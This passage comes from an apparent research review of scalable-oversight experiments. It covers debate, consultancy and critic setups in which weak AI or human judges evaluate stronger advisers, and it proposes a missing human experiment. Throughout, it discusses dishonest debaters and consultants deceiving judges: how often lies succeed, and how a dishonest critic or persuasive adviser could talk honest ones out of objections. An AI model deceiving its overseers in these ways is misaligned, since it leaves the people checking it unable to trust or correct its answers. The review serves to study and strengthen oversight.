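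A judge can therefore score higher and still provide worse oversight. Suppose an adviser is right on 84% of questions (the only real figure in this example). One judge accepts 90% of the right answers and rejects 20% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 79%. A second judge, who hears a debate, accepts 80% of the right answers and rejects 50% of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of about 75%. But the second judge accepts wrong answers on only 8% of all questions, compared with nearly 13% for the first, so debate is the better choice for someone who wants to avoid dangerous mistakes.

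### A critic whose claims the judge checks

Newer judge models can sometimes benefit from hearing an opponent even when nothing is hidden from them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, May 2026) showed this on 976 programming problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which require inferring a rule from examples and applying it to a new grid. One model proposed an answer and defended it. A critic, which was another copy of the same model, argued for or against the answer depending on whether it agreed, so neither had to defend a view it judged false. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. The study compared this setup with one in which the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

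The score is macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. A judge that approves everything scores poorly. If 65% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 65% but its macro-F1 is only 0.39. The table gives gains in percentage points, each equal to 0.01 of macro-F1. It also shows how often judges that reached a correct verdict had done some checking of their own.

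| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

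With a simpler prompt for the judge, the first gain shrank to 7.3 points but remained significant.

Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and if the judge treats the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two unsuccessful pairings, the critic was only about as good as the judge at telling them apart, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said.

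The overall gap in ability between debater and judge doesn't explain the results nearly as well. The larger Qwen debater solved 73.7% of the programming problems alone and its judge solved 65.2%, a gap of 8.5 points. The gap for gpt-oss was almost the same, at 8.7 points, but debate helped considerably with Qwen and hardly at all with gpt-oss.

Where debate succeeded, the judges had checked answers almost as often without a critic, so the critic probably helped by showing them where to look. For example, it might name an input that makes the program fail, which the judge can then work through. Most of the benefit came from the judges' approval rate for wrong answers, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain. Later rebuttals changed at most 6% of the verdicts and did not improve the score.

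The experiment tested only five pairings, and in each one the two proposed conditions were either both present or both absent. It therefore can't show whether a superior critic would be enough without a judge who checks, or whether a judge who checks would be enough without a superior critic. The successful pairings also used the most capable models.

Programming problems and grid puzzles contain everything the judge needs, so they test reasoning much more than knowledge. I expect the critic's advantage over the judge to carry over to GPQA questions more easily than the judge's ability to check the critic's claims. The judge might have no way to check them. If a critic says that two compounds will not separate in the laboratory, for instance, an outsider can't work through an example to find out.

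The critics also had no incentive to deceive the judges. In the successful pairings, the judges' scores were within 3 points of the critic's own score. This helps when the critic is honest, but it could also mean that a dishonest critic would badly mislead the judges. The experiment hardly tested this, because the critics mostly erred by approving wrong answers and seldom invented faults in right ones.

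### Advisers who may change their minds

Another approach gives the judge fewer disputes to settle. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, published in July 2026, two advisers start with different answers and look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, an adviser can keep its answer or adopt the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and the judge then gives a verdict.

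Jiang, Chen and colleagues tested this on GPQA, a related set called SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with the method, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. The method is defined for questions on which the advisers disagree and at least one is right. Tossing a coin between the two answers would score 50% on such questions, so the ordinary debates seem to have barely helped the judges.

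The paper's own theory explains where the improvement comes from. It assumes that the judge nearly always accepts an answer on which the advisers agree. If *t* is the share of questions on which they agree on the truth, *d* the share on which they still disagree, and *q* the judge's chance of settling a remaining dispute correctly, then

accuracy ≈ *t* + *d* × *q*

In a debate, neither adviser can give in, so the accuracy is *q*. As an invented example, suppose that with the new method the advisers end up agreeing on the right answer for 55% of the questions and on the wrong one for 25%, and still disagree on 20%. A judge with *q* = 0.5 would score 65% with the new method and 50% with debate, while a judge with *q* = 0.9 would score 73% and 90%. This fits the finding that the method helped the weakest judges but not the stronger ones.

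The improvement for weak judges is therefore little evidence about oversight. As the advisers agree more often, the judge has less to do, and the score increasingly measures the advisers' accuracy. Relying on their agreement can be a sensible way to get correct answers from honest models.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues assume that the advisers reason honestly, and they consider both methods similarly vulnerable if the advisers don't. That seems too generous to their own method. In a debate, one honest adviser is enough to keep an objection in front of the judge. When advisers can change their minds, a dishonest one may talk the honest one out of the objection, and the judge will then see two advisers who agree on a wrong answer. Two copies of one model may also agree because they make the same mistake.

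### What a weak model stands in for

Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* states the usual assumption that the weak model stands in for humans and the strong model for the much smarter systems humans may have to oversee. The analogy roughly holds, but people and weak models are outmatched by stronger systems in different ways.

*Inference only debate experiments using math problems* distinguishes experiments with an information gap, where the debaters have a text that the judge lacks, from those with a reasoning gap, where the debaters are better than the judge at answering and explaining. "Reasoning gap" is too narrow a term for GPQA, because Gemma 7B not only reasons worse than Gemini Pro 1.5 but has also learned fewer facts and recalls them less reliably. Any of these weaknesses could cause it to fail on a GPQA question, even when the debaters have no extra text.

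A human non-expert may reason well but lack knowledge of the subject, like a physicist who has never heard of an R-loop. Once a debater mentions R-loops, the physicist can search for the term. The AI judges in Kenton's experiment had no search engine, so they could check a claim about R-loops only against what they had learned in training.

Results from AI judges may underestimate how much debate helps people settle disputes that depend on logic. Jiang, Chen and colleagues argue that people can spot a logical inconsistency more easily than they can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge. Yet Gemini Pro 1.5 missed a simple logical flaw even after a debater had pointed it out. Most scientists would probably have seen that flaw, so debate might help them where it didn't help the model.

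For disputes about facts, the error could go in either direction. A person without web access may know less about the subject than a weak model, but a person with access can check the debaters' claims against independent sources, which could make debate far more useful than it was to the models. GPQA's non-experts had unrestricted web access, so an AI judge without a search tool is a poor stand-in for them.

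A judge may also make the same mistakes as the debaters. In all five of Elasky's pairings, the judge came from the same developer as the debaters and probably learned from similar data. If both learned the same misconception about collisions, for example, a wrong argument based on it will seem natural to the judge. Kenton and colleagues noticed that their Gemini judges rated GPT-3.5's arguments lower than its abilities would suggest, and they speculate that models favour their own family. Human non-experts probably have different misconceptions from the models.

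The weak model may be the better stand-in for human overseers in the distant future, when AI systems could surpass people in reasoning as well as knowledge. It is a worse stand-in for a scientist supervising a model today in someone else's field.

Researchers could build closer substitutes by giving the AI judge a search engine and choosing a judge that reasons about as well as the debaters but lacks knowledge of one field. Such a judge is hard to make because developers train models on every field at once, but questions about discoveries made after the judge's training would create a similar gap in its knowledge. Researchers could also give half of the judges a short list of relevant facts, as Li and colleagues did for models that answered GPQA questions themselves. If the list made debate much more useful, missing facts would have been the main obstacle for these judges.

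It would also help to measure separately whether a judge can recognise a flaw. Since 2025, researchers have had collections of worked solutions in which experts have marked the errors. Models differ in how many of these errors they find, so one that finds few can judge one that finds many. Researchers could ask a judge to find the error without help, and then to say whether an error that a critic points out is real. The second task is much closer to what a debate requires. On some of these collections, the experts also did better than the best models tested at the time. Where that is still true, researchers can study the best models on tasks where experts outscore them, which GPQA no longer allows.

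The simplest way to check whether weaker AI models can stand in for human judges is to run the same kind of experiment with people. Carro and colleagues tried debate with both, and only the people corrected their judgments.

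## Oversight experiments with human judges

Experiments with human judges are much smaller than those with AI judges. One pilot collected only ten debates. The experiments also differ widely in what the judges lacked, which ranged from access to a single story to any knowledge of programming.

### A story that only the debaters have read

The 19 participants in Michael and colleagues' hidden-story experiment served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates from New York University's debate team, and six belonged to the research team. The stories averaged about 28,000 characters. In each round, a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 of verified quotations, and a consultant had twice as much space. The judge then stated how likely each answer was and decided whether to continue.

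In some sessions, GPT-4 took the part of the debaters or the consultant, but the judges were always people.

| Who argued | Method | Sessions | Judges' accuracy | Judges' average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

Some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answer keys, so the researchers estimate that even a perfect judge would have been right only 92.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Debate between people closed 80% of the gap between guessing and a perfect judge, and consultancy closed 56%. The difference between debate and consultancy is only just significant (P = 0.04). The groups were also not fully comparable, because the team added consultancy four months after the first debates and the mix of participants changed.

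The score in the last column penalises misplaced confidence. It is the base-2 logarithm of the probability the judge gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who puts 99% on the right answer loses almost nothing, while one who puts 99% on the wrong answer scores about −6.6. Giving each answer 50% and stopping at once scores −1, and only the judges of human debates did better than that on average. People who questioned GPT-4 as a consultant picked the right answer 80% of the time, but their average score was below −1. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

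Dishonest human consultants fooled the judge in 40% of their sessions. In about half of all the consultancies where the judge chose the wrong answer, the judge had failed to get the decisive evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can supply that evidence. When judges got debates wrong, the honest debater had neglected important evidence in 46% of cases, and the judge had overlooked a clear argument in 38%. These breakdowns of mistakes are based on only about 25 mistakes with each method. Michael and colleagues hope that more skilled debaters would reduce the mistakes in debates, though they accept that dishonest debaters would improve too.

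With GPT-4, debate had no advantage over consultancy, probably because GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges. When it acted as a consultant, judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer and only 74% if it defended the right one. Judges noticed its clumsy lies, but they also remained somewhat suspicious when it was honest.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* soon reported a clearer result with stronger AI debaters. Khan and colleagues hired 30 people to judge answers to questions about stories they could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after an AI debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the two answers. Debate brought them close to the 89% or more that the researchers expected from people who could read the stories.

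The judges in both experiments did not have the text but could understand quotes from it. Anyone who reads novels can understand a sentence quoted from a story, but a physicist may get little from one about R-loops.

### Code that the judge cannot read

A team at New York University wanted a wider gap, with advisers who understood things the judge did not. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots with five judges who could not program. Each judge saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which one the function would produce. The judge heard either a debate between two AI models or a single consultant, and could also search Bing.

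| Advisers | Questions | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Easier | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Harder | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

These samples are far too small to show that debate was worse. The near-perfect scores with a consultant troubled the team more. If dishonest consultants rarely fool judges, an opposing debater has little to expose, so the team concluded that the test was invalid rather than that debate had failed.

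The main obstacle was that the models argued badly for wrong answers. For example, one function counted sentences beginning with "I", and the input was "Hello world". A GPT-4 Turbo consultant assigned to defend an output of 1 appealed to the function's abstract and metaphorical meaning. Claude 3 Opus refused to help if its instructions contained a hint of misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched sides. Harder questions reduced the refusals, but the honest debaters made more mistakes on them. The team also gave the dishonest models a falsified record of what the program did at each step, but this barely helped.

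The gap was also narrower than planned. At least one judge worked through the code step by step and found the answer without relying on the models.

Judges almost never relied on search, making about one or two searches per session and opening fewer than one page on average. In several cases they searched only for a variable's name, not realising that programmers choose such names freely. The team had hoped that well-aimed searches would settle disputes, because a dishonest adviser could otherwise invent false but consistent rules for the programming language.

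Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates were about the same function. Given the numbers 8 and 3, the published code returns 222. But it looks like a routine for writing numbers in another base, and 8 in base 3 is 22, which was the other option. A judge who guessed the function's purpose and looked up the conversion would have found good support for the wrong output, as the cell biologist did with the puck question. It is unclear whether this misled the judges.

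### Answering what one knows

Bowman and colleagues chose questions that many people cannot answer because they never studied the subject. Their participants answered 100 exam questions after chatting with an AI model as much as they liked, then another 100 without the model or the web. The four people in the published results scored 57% alone and 75% with the model. The model by itself scored between 57% and 66%, depending on the prompt. A rough estimate for experts was 90%.

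The participants described sensible ways of questioning the model. They learned to trust it on facts and to doubt its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Some asked about each option separately, restarting the chat each time to see whether the model would contradict itself. The participants saw the right answer after every question, so they could find out which methods worked, but a real overseer often could not do this.

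Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found little sign that this questioning helped. On the exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. They did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

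The transcripts make this plausible but don't prove it. People probably ask more about hard questions, so longer conversations would tend to have more mistakes even if the questioning helped. The strategy also can't explain a similar gain on Bowman's other task, where participants had five minutes to answer a question about a long story. None of them could know the story in advance, and the number of messages on that task had no clear relation to accuracy.

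The strategy can raise accuracy without any oversight. For example, suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 60, while the model answers 60% of each group correctly.

| Who answers | Correct on the 40 known questions | Correct on the other 60 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 40 | 15 | 55% |
| The model alone | 24 | 36 | 60% |
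| The person, accepting the model's answer when unsure | 40 | 36 | 76% |

These scores are close to the real ones, and the pair beats both the person and the model. But the person never evaluates anything the model says. Of the model's 40 mistakes, the person overrules 16, on questions where they needed no help, and accepts the other 24. The person would never catch a model that lied only about things they didn't know.

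The benefit also disappears as models improve. Suppose a better model correctly answers all 40 of the questions the person knows and 54 of the other 60. The model alone and the pair both score 94%, because the person catches none of the six mistakes.

The strategy gains even less on Google-proof questions. GPQA's non-experts had a chance-corrected score of 0.12, so a non-expert might know about 12 answers in 100. If they gave those answers and accepted the original model's answers on the rest, with the model right 60% of the time, the pair would score about 65%. Any much larger gain would have to come from judging the model's answers, so these questions test oversight better than ordinary exam questions do.

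### Checking one adviser on the web

Recchia and colleagues then tried questions whose answers participants were unlikely to know. In a preliminary experiment, 192 people answered with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. They scored 69% after chatting with it freely, and 73% if they had first read its arguments for both possible answers. According to their longer account, the opposing arguments helped when the model was wrong. But copying the model's answer every time would have worked at least as well overall.

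The main experiment comes closer than any other published one to testing an overseer with a search engine. In it, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The researchers wrote or reworded the questions so that searching for the exact text would not turn up the answer. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to each question, knowing that it was usually right, and researched it online for about 20 minutes. They were not allowed to use other AI models.

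With GPT-4's help, the judges scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 75%. As in the biology trial where novices did worse than their AI advisers, the judges did no better than the AI helping them. Their research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though by a smaller amount. Several said they had found nothing that contradicted the AI. That is weak evidence when it comes from a non-expert, who may not know where to look for a contradiction or how to recognize one.

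One remedy is to have the AI suggest what to look up, as a reader of the New York University post also proposed. Half of Recchia's participants received six research questions from GPT-4 with each answer, and this group scored 73%. Experts later reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong. They judged at least one suggestion in each set likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, but on average only 39% of the suggestions met that standard.

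In this experiment, the model that had made the mistake also wrote the search suggestions. An opposing debater would have a reason to propose searches that expose the mistake, and a judge could compare the two sides' suggestions, so debate might still make web search more useful.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports similar deference among people answering questions on which the AI model had low confidence. With one form of help, they adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they found the right answer only 29% of the time. People who answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show the same over-reliance, so the order in which an overseer sees information may matter.

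### Specialist facts without a search engine

Carro and colleagues (October 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar facts about ten scientific and technological developments, including nuclear fusion, exoplanets and 3D-printed organs. They collected 507 human judgments across five experiments. Each person chose between two statements, then either read three short rounds of argument by Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned it as a consultant, and then chose again.

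In the main debate experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for 92 people and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% for the 80 people who had a consultant.

Of the 54 people who were wrong before the debate, 19 (35%) switched to the right answer, while only 4 of the 38 who were right (11%) switched to the wrong one. Consultants changed minds about equally often in either direction, correcting 16 of 39 people and misleading 18 of 41. They also raised average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving overall accuracy.

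The gain of 16 percentage points probably exaggerates the benefit of debate because the 92 people's initial accuracy was unusually low. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and chose an answer again before a group discussion. Including them brings the total to 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from about 48% to 59%. A gain of 10 points is still worthwhile, but these judges still got about two in five questions wrong.

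Combining independent votes helped more than discussion. When the researchers grouped judges of the same debate in threes and took the majority verdict, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, and weighting votes by confidence gave 65.3%. People who discussed the debate together were about as accurate after the discussion as they were after reading the debate.

The gap in this experiment is mainly in knowledge, because the questions are simple for anyone who knows the subject. No outside experts checked the statements. The instructions barred judges from using the internet, chatbots or books, so in the debate about supersonic passenger flights, for example, they could not check the honest debater's statement that Concorde entered service in 1976.

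The rules may also have made the lies easier to catch. To keep the two sides distinct, the researchers required each debater to defend a broad position as well as the specific statement. The dishonest debater in the supersonic example therefore had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Someone who vaguely remembered Concorde could reject this without understanding aviation policy. A wrong answer to a GPQA question seldom requires defending such a broad false claim.

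Strong opinions may limit the benefit of debate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Debate led to higher accuracy in both groups, but the gain was larger for people with mainstream views.

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to AI models, whose results were more varied than the paper's title suggests.

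| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (main experiment) | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of these models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they didn't have the disadvantage that debate was supposed to make up for. GPT-5.2 was far more accurate before reading anything than people were after a debate. The results show that debate helped people more, not that people are better judges.

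To create room for improvement, the researchers also instructed models to hold a true or a false belief about each topic, which lowered their initial accuracy to around 50%. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by about 10 points and GPT-4o's by 7, but made little difference to GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4. Instructed beliefs are a poor substitute for human ones, because the prompt told the models both to answer from their assigned perspective and to revise it if they met strong reasons. A model that stuck to its answer may just have been following the first instruction.

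### An experiment that is still missing

No one appears to have published an experiment in which human non-experts with web search judge debates on GPQA-type questions. Kenton and colleagues, who used GPQA with AI judges, left human judges to future work. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael mentions the lack of positive results on such questions as a gap in the evidence and expects debate to need a lot of human feedback to work.

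Each of the closest studies lacks something essential. In the New York University pilots, which combined debate with search, the judges hardly searched and the models couldn't lie well. Recchia's participants searched at length but heard from only one adviser. None of them researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answer, so it is also unknown how hard the questions were with the web alone. Carro's judges heard both sides but couldn't look anything up.

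It is therefore unknown whether people would turn a debater's objection into a useful search. The dishonest debater can suggest search terms too, and these may lead to a genuine page that doesn't apply to the question, such as the one with the formula for a rod hit in the middle.

It is also unclear whether debate would work better than ordinary use of a good model. Most studies compare debate with assigned consultancy. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a leading model that gave its own answer.

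A suitable experiment would put non-experts into four groups: web search alone, search with one adviser, debate without search, and debate with search. About 250 judgments per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in Michael's study (74% versus 84%). At half an hour each, the roughly 1,000 judgments would take about 500 hours. This is manageable, since Recchia's participants spent about 1,700 hours on research, although people with doctorates would cost more per hour than freelancers.

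The researchers would first need to check that the dishonest advisers can fool people, since the New York University team could not get this to happen in its pilots. They could also record the judges' searches and mark which ones a debater had suggested. Finally, they could give some judges a short list of relevant facts, as in the test proposed for AI judges, to help show how much missing knowledge had held people back.
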